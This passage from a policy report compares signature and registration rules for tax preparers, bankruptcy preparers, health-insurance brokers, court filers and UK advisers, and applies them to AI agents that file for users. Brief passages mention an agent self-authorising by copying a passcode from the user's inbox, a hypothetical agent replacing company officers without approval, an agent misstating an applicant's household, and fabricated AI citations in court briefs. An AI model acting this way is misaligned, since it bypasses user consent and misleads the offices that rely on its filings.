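Between 2010 and 2013, the share of returns with a declared preparer fell from 58.5% to 57.2%. Had it stayed the same, the IRS would have received about 1.9 million more such returns in 2013. Some of this shortfall may be returns whose preparers stopped signing them.

Better and cheaper home software would also produce this fall, though, as would a mixture of the two. The timing doesn't help distinguish between these explanations, because the share fell slightly faster in the three years before the rule than in the three years after it. The figures are consistent with a large number of ghost preparers, but they don't show that there are many.

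Ghost preparers, who are paid to prepare returns but don't sign them, can also make a signature rule look successful. Suppose careful preparers file 900 returns, of which 9 have errors, and careless preparers file 100, of which 10 have errors. The error rate for prepared returns is 19 in 1,000, or 1.9%. If the careless preparers stop signing after a new rule takes effect, the IRS counts only the other 900 as prepared returns, and the error rate falls to 1.0%. The same 19 returns are still wrong, but the IRS now attributes 10 of them to taxpayers who appear to have prepared their own.

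An office that tracked errors only in filings from declared AI agents could be misled in the same way, so it would have to measure errors in all the filings it received.

### Preparers the IRS can identify still make mistakes

Math errors and mismatches say little about whether a preparer understands tax law. To find that out, investigators have posed as customers.

GAO had tax returns prepared at 19 outlets of tax preparation chains for a 2006 report and by 19 randomly selected preparers in 2014. Both times, only two of the 19 got the refund right. In the first round, White recounts, the errors ranged from $1,708 too little to $1,956 too much. Five outlets overstated the refund by exactly $1,956, probably because they had all misunderstood the same thing. In the second round, the errors ranged from $52 too little to $3,718 too much, and 12 of the 19 preparers left out income such as cash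 tips.

The PTIN became compulsory between GAO's two rounds. Comparing them is a weak test of its effect, because the samples were tiny and GAO chose the preparers differently each time. Still, if the PTIN had greatly improved preparers' work, more than two of them would probably have calculated the correct refund in 2014.

In random audits covering tax years 2006 to 2009, GAO found errors on an estimated 60% of prepared returns and 50% of self-prepared ones. Yet in 2011, math errors appeared on only 1.3% of prepared returns and 6.8% of self-prepared ones. Professional software does the arithmetic correctly, but people with a business or a complicated family situation are more likely to hire a preparer, and their returns contain errors that only an audit finds. AI agents may well show the same pattern more strongly, since an agent can do perfect arithmetic on false information.

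A more recent undercover study found inventions of just this kind. During the 2025 filing season the Center for Taxpayer Rights, a non-profit organisation that Nina Olson now runs, sent testers to preparers without credentials in six states. They made 53 visits and used three scenarios, which Accounting Today's *Mystery shoppers find widespread problems at tax preparers* describes:

- *Unmarried parents living with their two children.* Preparers got the filing status, the Child Tax Credit and the refund wrong.
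- *Two adults and a young child.* Every return listed the child in the wrong legal category and claimed the wrong credits and refund.
- *A person with a job and a business run from home.* Every return misreported the business income, partly because of excessive home office deductions and missing cash income.

According to Journal of Accountancy's *Uncredentialed tax preparer errors included fictitious deductions, review shows*, some preparers estimated deductions or made them up. They also routinely failed to ask relevant questions about income and who lived in the household. The AI agent that applied for rent support also failed to ask the woman about her son.

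The Center campaigns for stricter rules, and it chose scenarios that often lead to mistakes, so its results overstate the error rate on a typical return. The study also doesn't measure the effect of a PTIN, because it didn't compare preparers with and without one. Still, the finding that every preparer got one scenario wrong is hard to dismiss.

### What the 94% figure means

Supporters of licensing tax preparers often cite the finding that, for tax year 2021, preparers without credentials accounted for about 94% of the audit adjustments on prepared returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit. The Taxpayer Advocate Service gives the underlying numbers, which could still change because the IRS had not finished its audits. The last row of the table is calculated from those numbers.

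| Prepared returns claiming the credit | Preparers with credentials | Preparers without credentials | Share without credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | 3,307,125 | 12,500,722 | 79% |
| Audits | 5,912 | 63,215 | 91% |
| Audits that led to more tax | 3,434 | 50,592 | 94% |
| Audits that led to more tax, as a share of audits | 58% | 80% | |

Preparers without credentials filed most of these returns, and the IRS audited their returns nearly three times as often. If it had audited both groups at the same rate and found problems as often as it did, the share of adjustments from preparers without credentials would have been about 84%. This calculation could be too generous to these preparers, because the IRS may have had good reasons for choosing more of their returns. Still, the last row is a better guide to quality than the 94%, and it suggests that they make more mistakes.

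The IRS could sort these preparers into groups only because they had all identified themselves. The comparison is therefore about credentials and doesn't cover ghost preparers, who don't sign the returns they are paid to prepare.

### What the IRS can do with the number

A preparer's number also lets the IRS see patterns that no single return reveals. Some children claimed for a child tax credit had an IRS-issued number because they couldn't get a Social Security number. In *IRS Preparer-Level Treatment Tests*, Masken reports that about 1% of preparers accounted for 60% of these children. Such claims can be legal, and the preparers may simply have served immigrant neighbourhoods. But the IRS then knew which preparers to write to when the form changed.

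The best evidence that contacting preparers works comes from a randomised trial. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a US government unit that tests federal programmes, worked with the IRS on a warning called Letter 5025 and reported the trial in *Increasing Voluntary Tax Compliance for Return Preparers*. The trial's main group was 4,445 preparers whose clients' returns had contained likely errors the year before and whom the IRS had not contacted for three years. Each preparer was randomly assigned to receive one of two versions of the letter or no letter. In December 2020 the IRS sent letters to 3,555 of them and nothing to the other 890.

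In the next filing season, 31.9% of the returns from preparers who got no letter contained a likely error. The rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for preparers who got one, with an uncertainty range of 0.6 to 3.7 points. Credits with likely errors fell by $13,104 per preparer, and total refunds fell by $36,351. The clearer wording in the new version of the letter made no detectable difference.

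The office multiplied the fall in refunds by the number of preparers who got a letter and put the savings at $129 million. That may be too high. Counting only credits that probably contained errors gives $47 million, and the rest might include valid credits that nervous preparers stopped claiming. Some preparers may also have responded by leaving their PTIN off a few returns, which would lower the refunds recorded under it without saving the government anything. Even $47 million is a large saving for a few thousand letters.

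The letter had much less effect on another 2,725 preparers whom the IRS had already contacted in the previous three years. Their error rate fell by 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. The Office of Evaluation Sciences suggests that the effect of repeated contact may fade. Another possibility is that preparers who ignored earlier warnings are harder to influence.

The IRS also sends staff to visit preparers. According to *IRS Should Test Videoconference Visits with Paid Preparers*, the agency estimated that visits protected about $118 million a year from 2017 to 2020 and cost $3.3 million a year, or about $36 for each dollar spent. This estimate deserves less weight than the trial because the agency was assessing its own work.

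The IRS can send letters to and visit only the preparers it can identify, so it mostly misses ghost preparers, who don't sign the returns they prepare. Letters and visits are also rare. GAO found in 2022 that the programme responsible for them could reach less than 2% of preparers in 2021. Giving preparers an identification number seems to do some good when the IRS acts on it, which supports White's argument, but the agency seldom does. An office that plans to number AI agents should budget for staff to read the data.

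### Oregon's licences

Oregon and California regulated preparers long before the federal PTIN rule, and GAO's *Tax Preparers* (2008) compared the two states. Oregon required new preparers to take 80 hours of classes, pass an exam that nearly half of applicants failed, and work under a more experienced licence holder. California required 60 hours of classes, registration and a $5,000 bond, but no exam. Both states exempted some professionals, such as certified public accountants.

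GAO used federal returns for 2001 that the IRS had picked at random for research, and counted a return as accurate if the tax was right to within $100. After allowing for differences such as the complexity of the returns, it found that the odds of a paid preparer's return being accurate were 72% higher in Oregon than in the rest of the country, and 22% lower in California. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so if half of similar returns elsewhere were accurate, about 63% would be accurate in Oregon.

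The average Oregon return needed about $250 less in corrections than a similar return elsewhere. Across 1.56 million filers, that comes to more than $390 million in extra federal tax. Oregon's scheme cost about $6 million a year, including the time preparers spent studying, so it would have paid for itself if it caused even 2% of the difference.

It is uncertain whether the licences caused any of this. GAO had no figures from before the licences, and some states without regulation also did better than the national average. The $250 figure also covers people who did their own returns, and licensing preparers could hardly have affected them. Only 49% of Oregon taxpayers declared a paid preparer, compared with 58% nationally. GAO suggests the licences may have reduced the supply of preparers and raised prices. Some of the Oregon taxpayers who declared no paid preparer may also have used unlicensed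 ones who didn't sign.

The contrast with California suggests that an exam and supervision do more than registration and classes, but two states are far too few to settle the question. The recent undercover visits are also evidence against relying on licences alone. Oregon was one of the six states visited, and every return in two of the scenarios was wrong, so Oregon's must have been too.

Neither state could check its results by looking up returns. California did not require preparers to put their registration number on returns. Oregon required a licence number, but preparers often entered a different number, such as their Social Security number.

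### How to test a rule for AI agents

A regulator introducing identifiers for AI agents could avoid most of these difficulties if it planned the test before the rule began. For tax returns, the test might work like this:

1. *Audit returns before the rule starts.* The IRS takes a random sample of all returns, including those that look self-prepared, and asks each filer whether software chose any of the figures. This supplies the baseline that the PTIN programme lacked.
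2. *Draw lots for the start dates.* A third of deployers begin in the first year, a third in the second and the rest in the third. The most careful companies then can't all go first, and the IRS can compare deployers under the rule with those still waiting.
3. *Keep other changes separate.* If the IRS also wants new electronic filing checks, it introduces them for every deployer on the same day.
4. *Test the identifier and the penalty separately.* In each year's group, half the deployers only attach an identifier, while the other half must also pay for errors. Otherwise nobody will know which of the two made the difference.
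5. *Decide in advance what counts as success.* Masken describes IRS tests of letters and visits in which a preparer counted as a success if the share of clients with suspicious returns fell by five percentage points. The IRS set that figure while designing the tests, so nobody could choose a flattering one later.
6. *Keep every deployer in its original group.* If a company stops declaring its agent, its returns still count with those of the companies it started with.

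The last step would require every deployer, including those still waiting to start, to give the evaluators a list of the returns its agent worked on, because the returns alone won't provide this data. Deployers would be more willing to give honest lists if the law barred examiners from using the lists to choose audits. An unregistered agent would appear only in the random sample of all returns, and only if the filer told the truth about it.

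According to Masken's account, the IRS included only preparers with an active PTIN in its tests, because it thought the others needed a different kind of treatment. That was sensible for testing a letter about tax rules, but a test of an identification rule needs to include people who avoid identification.

The number of audits needed is a bigger obstacle. Suppose 10% of agents' returns contain an invented deduction and the regulator hopes the rule will cut this to 8%. To detect that drop by the usual statistical standards, it would need about 3,200 audits in each group. That seems manageable for an agency that audited about 69,000 prepared returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit for a single tax year.

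This calculation treats each return as independent evidence, but returns from the same agent tend to contain the same mistakes. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of audits per deployer and *r* measures how alike one deployer's returns are. An *r* of 0 means they are no more alike than returns from different deployers, and 1 means they are identical. With 100 audits per deployer and an *r* of only 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about 6. Each group would then need about 19,000 audits spread over 190 deployers, and the market may not have that many.

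Staggered start dates help because the IRS can also compare each deployer with itself before and after its start date. Undercover tests would help even more if the IRS gave every agent the same 500 sets of invented tax papers each month. These tests would not show what happens when users lie to their agents or stop using an agent that asks too many questions, so the IRS would still need to audit some real returns.

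A regulator might prefer to randomize by user, since there are millions of users. It could put an identifier on the returns of a random half of one agent's users, then compare rates of error and fraud between the two halves. But a deployer worried about the identified half would probably fix its agent for everyone, so the comparison would show no effect even though the rule had worked.

The IRS met the same problem when it wrote to preparers' clients, because a letter to one client could make the preparer more careful with all the others. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Increasing voluntary tax compliance through outreach to clients of return preparers* describes a trial with 86,446 clients of 1,994 preparers. The trial randomly chose which preparers would have clients who got letters, then randomly chose which of those clients would get one. Among clients who got no letter, evaluators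 could then compare those whose preparer had other clients who got one with those whose preparer had no clients who did. An Office of Evaluation Sciences plan for a 2025 trial also varies the share of each preparer's clients who get a letter.

A regulator could randomly choose which deployers of AI agents take part in a trial, then randomly set the share of each deployer's users who get an identifier, perhaps none, a tenth or half. If errors fell among all users at the deployers where only a tenth had identifiers, the threat of being traced would explain the drop, and the regulator might not need to put an identifier on every return. Participating companies would complain, fairly, that they bore costs their competitors did not. The regulator could waive their registration fees during the trial, which would cost very little compared with requiring identifiers across the industry for a decade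 without finding out whether they helped.

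## Signature rules for other people who file for others

In the United States, bankruptcy petition preparers, health insurance brokers and lawyers must identify themselves on what they file for others, as tax preparers must. The United Kingdom is introducing similar rules for people who deal with company registers and tax offices on others' behalf. Some of these helpers hide their involvement, as ghost preparers do. In health insurance, by contrast, applications carried valid broker numbers, but many of the customers had never agreed to the applications.

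### Bankruptcy petition preparers

Section 110 of the US Bankruptcy Code covers anyone paid to prepare bankruptcy forms for a debtor, apart from the debtor's lawyer and that lawyer's supervised staff. The preparer must sign each document and print a name and address, according to the statute's text in GovInfo's *Penalty for persons who negligently or fraudulently prepare bankruptcy petitions*. If the preparer is a company, an officer or another responsible person must sign for it, as Counsel Stack's *11 U.S.C. § 110* shows. The federal tax rules let only an individual sign as preparer, so section 110 is a better model for a company that runs an AI agent.

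The signature is followed by an identifying number, which is the Social Security number of each person who prepared the document or helped with it. No agency issues a special number for preparers, so nobody vets them or keeps a register of them. The preparer must also give the debtor a notice explaining that petition preparers are not lawyers and can't give legal advice. Both sign the notice, the preparer under penalty of perjury, according to the text on Justia.

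The penalties are harsher than those for tax preparers. The 2004 version of the law, also on GovInfo, allowed a fine of up to $500 for each failure to sign, unless the preparer had reasonable cause. Since Congress amended the section in 2005, a court must triple the fine if the preparer concealed who prepared the document. With the fine tripled, leaving both the signature and the number off one petition can cost $3,000, compared with $130 for the same omissions on a tax return. The court can also order the preparer to give up the fee and pay the debtor at least $2,000 in damages, so the debtor doesn't need to start a separate lawsuit.

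Concealing a paid preparer is also harder in bankruptcy. Debtors without lawyers state on the petition whether they paid a non-lawyer to help with the forms, and if so, whom. A trustee then questions every debtor under oath, usually within weeks, whereas years may pass before anyone asks a ghost tax preparer's client who prepared the return.

Some preparers still don't identify themselves. Case notes from the American Bankruptcy Institute describe a Wisconsin preparer who left her signature, name, address and number off papers for several debtors. In a case on the legal database Casemine, three men filed a petition with forged signatures and false information, without the debtor's knowledge. The court found that two of them had acted as petition preparers. These cases don't establish how common such violations are.

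The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit has already applied section 110 to software. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), it held that a company selling access to a bankruptcy website was a petition preparer. The company's program chose which property the customer could protect from creditors and where each item went on the forms, and the court held that this was also practising law without a licence. An AI agent that completes a whole petition would make the same choices. Its deployer could sign every page and still break the law, unless Congress or the states created an exception.

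### Health insurance brokers

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the federal health insurance marketplace, which sells subsidised plans in most states. Brokers, including insurance agents, submit most of the applications. Each broker needs a state licence, a marketplace registration and a National Producer Number. GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026) found that CMS checks the producer numbers against a national licence database every week.

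Brokers are paid by the insurer, not the customer. The commission goes to the broker named on the enrolment, so even a dishonest broker has a reason to enter an identification number. A ghost tax preparer collects the fee directly from the client, and so can leave the number off the return and still get paid. Subsidies sometimes cover the whole premium, so a customer enrolled secretly by a broker may never receive a bill.

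Brokers were supposed to get each customer's consent and keep a record of it, but CMS did not check before accepting an application. People GAO interviewed said brokers generally just attested to having consent, sometimes by ticking a box. Any registered broker who attested to consent could also look up a stranger using only a name and date of birth. The stranger's record showed the household's income, employment and contact details, and the last four digits of its members' Social Security numbers.

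Between January and August 2024, CMS received 183,553 complaints from people enrolled without their consent and 90,863 from people switched to another plan without their consent (CMS, 2024). People who are switched can lose access to their doctor or medicines. If the broker misstated the customer's income, the customer may also have to repay the subsidy.

In July 2024 CMS began blocking brokers from changing an enrolment unless they were already attached to it. A new broker had to join a three-way call with the customer and the marketplace's call centre. By October, complaints about switches had fallen by about 30%, and changes to the broker receiving the commission had fallen by nearly 90%. CMS also began blocking new broker-submitted applications that lacked a verifiable Social Security number or immigration documents.

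The calls were a weak check because staff confirmed the customer's identity with details a broker could easily find, such as name, address and date of birth. CMS officials told GAO that people had posed as customers. In GAO's own investigation, brokers also got applications through for two fictitious people.

GAO counted the complaints that CMS had confirmed in each year:

| Year of complaint | Enrolled without consent | Switched without consent |
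|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 48,787 | 17,761 |
| 2024 | Over 170,000 | 87,544 |
| 2025 | 270,521 | 29,083 |

Confirmed switches fell by two thirds in 2025, which is consistent with a block aimed mainly at switching. Unauthorised enrolments rose by more than half. Part of that rise may be earlier fraud reported late, since a person can complain in 2025 about an enrolment from 2024.

A CMS fact sheet is more positive, reporting that complaints of both kinds fell by 31% between the first ten months of 2024 and the same months of 2025. It puts the 2024 figure at 180,750, although CMS had earlier reported more than 274,000 complaints for the first eight months alone. The agency had changed its counting method and warns against comparing the two figures. Complaints are also a poor measure of this kind of fraud because victims may not notice it. CMS estimates that about 200,000 people had their plans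 switched without consent in 2025, roughly seven times the number of confirmed complaints in GAO's table.

### Passcodes for customers

California, Georgia and New Mexico, which have their own marketplaces, use one-time passcodes. The customer receives a code and must give it to the broker before the broker can continue. California also accepts a three-way call, and Georgia requires a code only when a new broker takes over. Officials in two of the three states told GAO that unauthorised enrolment was not a significant problem there. CMS officials said the states' stronger controls may be the reason, but GAO cautions that these states may differ from other states in ways besides their controls.

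The federal marketplace has now adopted a similar rule. CMS's *EDE Change Request (CR) 109* (2026) gave the websites that brokers use until 12 October 2026 to require the customer's authorisation for every application, through a passcode, a link or something similar. Each code works once and expires within 15 minutes, and the authorisation lasts for the plan year unless the customer picks another broker. The customer must first prove their identity for riskier applications, which include new applications, changes of broker and plans that cost the customer $30 a month or less.

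*CMS tells agents to prepare for ACA open enrollment* (Rupe, 2026) describes a move from relying on a broker's number alone to explicitly linking the broker and the customer. This link resembles a delegation credential but is much simpler.

The codes go to the phone number or email address on the application, so an existing customer's code could go to a broker instead. GAO found the same contact details on many different people's applications, and some appeared to belong to brokers. The identity check should catch some of these cases. CMS also tells brokers never to enter their own details, but a dishonest broker will ignore that.

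A passcode is even weaker when the helper is an AI agent. Many people let an agent read their email so it can deal with paperwork. If the code arrives there, the agent can copy it into the form and authorise itself. The illustrator's agent did something similar when it entered the PIN she had supplied at the start. A rule for agents should require the code to be sent somewhere the agent can't reach, such as a separate app that opens only with the user's fingerprint.

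### Suspending the right brokers

High activity counts helped CMS identify suspect brokers. Some ran 600 to 1,000 customer searches in a day or submitted more than 800 enrolments, which suggested that several people were sharing one login. Submitting 800 enrolments in eight hours would leave 36 seconds for each. In March 2024 CMS made brokers log in again every 12 hours instead of every 30 days, and officials saw a large fall in the number of sessions. A volume test would not work for AI agents, because one agent can honestly submit 800 applications in a morning.

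Between June and October 2024, CMS suspended 850 brokers on reasonable suspicion of fraud or abuse. In May 2025 it told GAO it had reinstated them to better follow its own legal procedures. *Marketplace Mismanagement*, by the broker trade association NABIP, counts 678 terminations between June and September 2024 and 491 reinstatements (72%). It argues that CMS punished honest brokers while call centres and private firms exploited the system. Reinstatement doesn't prove a broker was innocent, but a regulator that has to reverse most of its suspensions will frighten honest firms more than dishonest ones.

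CMS has since become stricter, and in the summer of 2026 it announced termination notices for 100 brokers who had submitted implausibly many applications without details such as Social Security numbers. Rupe (2026), in *Industry groups urge caution in the wake of CMS action*, reports that the brokers had 30 days to respond, and that one trade group feared automated screening would catch legitimate brokers.

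In September, CMS stopped registering new brokers and ended the coverage of more than 760,000 people whose enrolments it called unauthorised (Hughes, 2026, *CMS freezes new ACA broker registrations for 2027, culls ‘unauthorized’ enrollees*). NABIP sued over the freeze on 15 October (Casolo, 2026, *Agent, broker group sues CMS to block ACA registration freeze*). Brokers told Marketplace that the crackdown was causing chaos (Marketplace, 2026, *Lawsuit challenges freeze on new health insurance brokers ahead of open enrollment*). A freeze seems a crude remedy because it shuts out honest newcomers and leaves dishonest brokers who are already registered in place.

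### Court papers

In federal civil cases, Rule 11 requires a party's lawyer to sign every paper, or the party to sign if they have no lawyer. By presenting the paper to the court, the signer certifies that after a reasonable inquiry they believe its legal arguments and factual claims have proper support. On a tax return, the illustrator declares only what she knows and believes, but Rule 11 also requires the signer to inquire first. A drafter could attach the same duty to a deployer's signature.

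Courts have enforced signature rules against lawyers who used AI. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (July 2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case after one added false citations from ChatGPT and the others failed to catch them. In February 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit sanctioned a lawyer who used AI to draft much of a brief, did not check the result, and then gave evasive answers about it. Bloomberg Government's *Don't Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans* (2026), an opinion piece by the tax practitioner Pramod Kumar Siva, recounts the Fifth Circuit case.

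Some judges also want a separate statement about AI. Siva points to a 2023 standing order from a federal judge in Texas that requires lawyers to certify that a human has checked any AI-written text, and urges the Tax Court to adopt a similar rule for citations. The Fifth Circuit declined to adopt a special rule because existing law already requires accuracy. That seems right for lawyers, since the court knows who signed, and a lawyer who doesn't check citations may not read a certificate carefully either. A person without a lawyer, though, might learn from such a certificate that chatbots invent cases.

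Some lawyers secretly write court papers that their clients then file as their own. Critics of this *ghostwriting* object that the lawyer escapes Rule 11 and that the client gets the leniency judges show to people without lawyers. In *Duran v. Carris* (2001), the Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit called it a misrepresentation to the court. The American Bar Association disagreed in 2007 and saw no need for disclosure, partly because a judge can usually tell from the quality of a paper that a lawyer helped. That argument is weaker now that anyone can use a chatbot to produce a paper that looks professional.

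As a compromise, Florida requires the paper to state that a lawyer helped, but not to name the lawyer. This makes lawyers more willing to give a little help, but leaves nobody to pursue if the help was bad.

In *Kruse v. Karlen*, a 2024 Missouri appeal, a litigant bore the penalty for a brief that did not name the consultant he said he had hired. Karlen had no lawyer, and 22 of the 24 case citations in the brief he filed were false. He said that the online consultant had claimed to be a California lawyer and charged less than 1% of what a lawyer would have cost, and that he had not known the consultant would use AI. The court dismissed his appeal and ordered him to pay the other side $10,000.

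### People who cannot pay for help

Karlen made a bad bargain, but many people have no better option. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans get no legal help or too little for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. A retired paralegal might spend an hour helping a neighbour reply to an eviction notice, but not if she had to sign the reply and risk a sanction. A charity might withdraw its AI agent for the same reason. Some of the people who lose this help will not find a lawyer and will miss the deadline to respond, and in an eviction case they can lose their home as a result.

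Checks on users can also drive people away. CBS News' *ACA sign-ups expected to decline again with enrollees encountering new hurdles* cites a 20 November letter in which Americans for a Balanced Budget, a conservative advocacy group, said the new identity checks had led some health insurance customers to give up. The letter can't show how many people the checks deterred, because it comes from a campaigning group and premiums were also rising. But a 15-minute code is a bigger obstacle for someone who shares a phone or has run out of credit.

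But poor people also suffer most from bad help. Many victims of the broker fraud were on plans with large subsidies, and a surprise tax bill hurts them more than it would a richer person. Anonymous help is cheap partly because the helper doesn't pay for mistakes.

That reply justifies identifying the helper but not making every helper fully liable. The paralegal could give her name, state what she did, and face a penalty only if she was reckless or dishonest. The same terms would suit a charity's agent. Commercial deployers can bear more liability because they can spread the cost over many users. Some free tools would still disappear, so a legislature that adopts the rule should probably also fund legal aid.

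### Company filings in the United Kingdom

Companies House, the UK's register of companies, long accepted filings without checking who was behind them, which made it easy to register fictitious directors. A 2023 law on economic crime introduced identity checks. According to the law firm Gateley, people could verify their identities voluntarily from 8 April 2025, and the requirement for directors and the people who control companies began on 18 November 2025. Companies House rejects a company's annual confirmation statement if its directors have not done so (Companies House, 2025).

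Directors can do this themselves or through an authorised provider, such as an accountant, a solicitor or a company formation agent. Providers must be under UK anti-money-laundering supervision, so they already undergo some vetting.

Everyone who submits a document on a company's behalf will have to verify their identity, and outside firms will have to register as authorised providers. *Companies House presenter verification deadline changed*, from the accountancy body ICAEW, reports that this will now happen no sooner than November 2027, a year later than previously planned. DWF's *Delays to implementation of compulsory identity verification* confirms the postponement. Until then, anyone with a company's authentication code, which is in effect a password, can file online for it, so an AI agent that has the code looks the same as the director.

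Early figures show disruption. Law Debenture, a firm that sells corporate services, reports in *Companies House and ECCTA* that Companies House had issued about 4.5 million verification codes, but only 47% of directors had included theirs in a confirmation statement. The share of statements filed on time had fallen to 55%. Each director's deadline depends on the company's filing date, so some of the other 53% may not have been late. Neither figure measures whether the law has achieved its purpose of reducing the number of fictitious directors.

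### Tax advisers in the United Kingdom

The UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), began requiring tax advisers to register on 18 May 2026. ICAS's *Mandatory registration as a tax adviser with HMRC from May 2026* explains that the requirement covers anyone paid to deal with HMRC about someone else's tax, including by sending a return or making a phone call. The business registers, not each employee. ACCA's *Mandatory HMRC registration for UK tax advisers* cites an HMRC estimate that about 85,000 businesses will have to register.

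Registration is free and is being phased in until 31 March 2027, according to Solicitors Journal's *Tax advisers must register under new rules*. Advisers must meet minimum standards (HMRC, 2025), so the register does more than the American PTIN. Those who don't register face sanctions and could lose the right to act for clients, according to Solicitor News' *HMRC rolls out mandatory registration rules for tax advisers*. *HMRC's new mandatory tax adviser registration regime* (Smith and Ajakpomenyaharo, 2026) reports that ICAEW and other bodies had doubts about the regime's cost and effectiveness. Registration is still under way, so there are no results yet to show whether those doubts were justified.

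The wording might cover a company that charges for an AI agent and lets it send returns to HMRC. Unlike a PTIN, the registration can belong to a company. But if the agent uses the customer's own tax account, HMRC would see only the customer, just as it would if an unregistered adviser logged in with the client's password.

### Advice to American filing offices

In most US states, the secretary of state keeps the register of companies. In a paper on the website of the National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS), Docusign urges these offices to prepare for AI agents. Docusign sells electronic signatures and software for managing agreements, and the paper recommends the kind of records such companies could supply.

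The paper describes a hypothetical business owner who discovers that an AI agent has replaced her company's officers without her approval. For filings that are high-risk or carry a fee, it recommends a tamper-evident log of what the agent read, what it filed and which person approved the filing. The log would sit in a separate file alongside the filing and leave out the model's workings. The design is sensible and would help the owner show that she never approved the change.

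Docusign also advises states to declare AI-assisted filings legal but keep the human filer fully liable for their contents. This is simple for the filing office and convenient for companies that sell agents. But the business owner would be liable even if the log proved that the agent made the mistake.

### The rent application

The table compares these rules with the one for US tax preparers.

| Who files | Name or number | Check that the client agreed | Vetting | Penalty | Evasion so far |
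|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tax preparers | PTIN | Taxpayer's signature | Very little | $65 per omission, at least $5,000 for wilful errors | Preparers leave the section blank |
| Bankruptcy petition preparers | Name, address and Social Security number | Debtor's signature, then questions under oath | None | Up to $500 per failure, tripled for concealment, plus damages | Blank sections and forged signatures |
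| Marketplace brokers | National Producer Number | Broker's word until 2026, now a passcode or link | State licence and registration | Suspension or termination | Valid numbers without the customer's consent |
| People filing federal court papers | Signer's name and contact details | Party signs if there is no lawyer | Lawyers only | Sanctions that the judge chooses | Secret ghostwriting |
| People filing for UK companies | Directors' personal codes, with agents to follow | Company's authentication code | Identity checks, plus supervision of authorised providers | Rejected filing | Too early to tell |
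| UK tax advisers | Firm's registration | Client authorises the adviser | Minimum standards | Sanctions and loss of the right to act | Too early to tell |

Most of these rules would have done little to help the woman who applied for rent support. Her agent failed to ask about her son and wrongly stated that she lived alone. A number on the application would have led the benefit office to the software company, but only after someone noticed the mistake. A passcode would have confirmed that she wanted to apply, which she did. Vetting the company might not have revealed that its agent failed to ask the question.

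The passcode message would be more useful if it included the answers that matter most. Before accepting the application, the office could text her: "Your application states that you live alone and that nobody else in your home earns money. Is this correct?" She would have said no. The message should contain only two or three such statements, because few people will read twenty. It should go to her own phone, not to an inbox that the agent can open. If she has no phone, she could confirm by letter or at the office, and her claim should count from the day the agent submitted it so that she doesn't lose a month's rent while the office waits for her confirmation.

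The application form could also borrow the bankruptcy petition's question and ask who or what helped her. She might know only the charity's name, but that would be enough to start with if the software left off its number.

The office should also find out how the company makes money. If a funder pays it for each completed application, it has the same incentive as a broker on commission, and may submit applications for people who never asked. The office should therefore confirm new claims with the applicant before paying anyone. If someone later changes the applicant's phone number or bank account, the office should notify the applicant at both the old and new contact details. CMS sent its notices only to the new contact details, so a broker who changed a customer's address could keep the customer from finding out.
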